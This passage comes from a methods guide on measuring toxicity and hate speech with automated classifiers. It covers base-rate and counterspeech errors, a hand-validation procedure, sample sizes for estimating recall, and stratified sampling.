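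Differences this large are realistic. GPT-4o labelled 49% of the harmless Civil Comments that contained an offensive term as toxic, compared with 5.6% of those without one. If 5% of the harmless comments in one forum contain such terms and 30% in another, these rates imply that about 8% and 19% of the harmless comments would be flagged, so the second forum may have a higher flagged share only because its users swear more.

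Counterspeech is an even greater problem for BART-MNLI, which flagged every HateCheck case of it. Many people post condemnations after a racist attack, and if the model flags these posts, hate speech could appear to rise. The same error could distort comparisons of chatbots, because a refusal such as "I won't write hate speech about immigrants" resembles counterspeech. A chatbot that refuses more often might therefore appear more hateful.

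*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) describes a misleading comparison between test questions and a chatbot's replies. With a threshold of 0.5, a classifier labelled the questions offensive 3.5 times as often as the replies. It had learned this pattern from its training conversations, where messages in the questioner's position were 3.5 times as likely to be offensive as the replies. After the researchers corrected for this, the share of questions flagged fell by a factor of 3.5.

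The choice of measuring tool can change which of two collections appears more toxic. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) measured toxicity in text used to train language models. A classifier flagged 16.5% of documents in OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and 10.5% in S2ORC, a collection of academic papers. A word list flagged 13.8% in OpenWebText and 16.6% in S2ORC. Academic papers are unlikely to be more toxic than web pages, so the word list was probably matching technical or quoted terms.

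Comparing two models in the same language, on the same prompts, is safer than comparing languages. The *Aya Model* (2024) paper reports that two versions of Aya, a multilingual LLM, produced less toxic text than an earlier model, mT0x, in all 14 languages tested. That result would hold even if the classifier were too strict in some languages. The paper also found that every model produced much more toxicity in German and Portuguese than in the other languages. Perspective API may be stricter in those two languages, and the scores alone can't rule this out.

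### A validation procedure

A researcher can find out how large these errors are by checking a sample by hand:

1. Write down the definition of toxicity, and fix the model, hypothesis and decision rule before looking at any results. If several wordings are under consideration, choose between them on separate data.
2. Draw a random sample from the collection itself. Have at least two people label each text without seeing its score.
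3. Split the sample at random. Use the first part to set the threshold or fit the calibration curve.
4. Apply the result unchanged to the second part, and report recall and the false positive rate with 95% confidence intervals. For a comparison, do this separately for each group or model.
5. Run the classifier on the whole collection. Report the flagged share, the corrected share and the interval around it.

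The sample has to be random because a keyword search changes the base rate. Ofcom's *Hate of the Nation* classed 422,681 of 3,140,324 messages (13.5%) as plausibly hateful. Every message contained at least one of 334 keywords associated with hate speech, so the figure does not describe social media as a whole, and Ofcom warns that its findings are not representative.

The measured share of hateful text also depends on how annotators' votes are combined, and a classifier can't show which rule gives the true share. *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (2017), which introduced Davidson and colleagues' tweets, reports that a majority of annotators called 5% of the tweets hateful, but annotators unanimously called only 1.3% hateful.

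LLMs could provide the reference labels more cheaply than people, and Fat'hAlalim and colleagues used ChatGPT for validation. But an LLM can make the same mistakes as the model being checked, such as flagging harmless profanity, and these shared mistakes would not show up as disagreements. People still need to label enough texts to measure the LLM's errors.

### How many texts to label

When toxic texts are rare, the number of them in the sample limits how precisely we can measure recall. The table gives the size of the random sample for the final test, assuming recall of about 90%. Setting the threshold requires additional texts.

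| Toxic texts in the sample | 95% interval for recall (points) | Texts to label if 5% are toxic | Texts to label if 1% are toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±12 | 500 | 2,500 |
| 100 | ±6 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| 400 | ±3 | 8,000 | 40,000 |

Tufa and colleagues' German sample had 253 comments, of which only 13 were toxic. The word list found nine of them, a recall of 69%, with a 95% interval of about 42% to 87%.

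The correction formula is imprecise even with 2,000 labelled texts. If 1,900 of them are harmless, a measured false positive rate of 20% has an interval of about 18.2% to 21.8%. In the worked example, that uncertainty alone means the corrected share could be anywhere between 2.5% and 7.4%. Counting the toxic texts in the same sample gives 5%, with an interval of 4.1% to 6.0%. For a single collection, the researcher would do better to report the hand count than the corrected share.

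The classifier can still make the hand labelling more efficient. Wu and Resnick recommend labelling more texts from the score ranges that are rare. In the example, the researcher could label 1,000 flagged comments and 1,000 others, and weight the results by each group's share of the collection:

true share = 0.235 × toxic share of flagged texts + 0.765 × toxic share of the others

We would expect about 191 toxic comments in the first group and six or seven in the second, which again gives 5%. The interval shrinks from about ±1.0 to ±0.7 points, and random sampling would need about 3,800 labels to match that. The weights are essential because flagged comments make up a far larger share of the labelled sample than of the collection. Recall and the false positive rate need the same weighting.

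Reusing the calibrated classifier on text from later weeks or other collections saves more work, because it avoids a new hand count each time. This works only while the error rates or the calibration curve stay the same, so a long-running study needs a fresh labelled sample from time to time.
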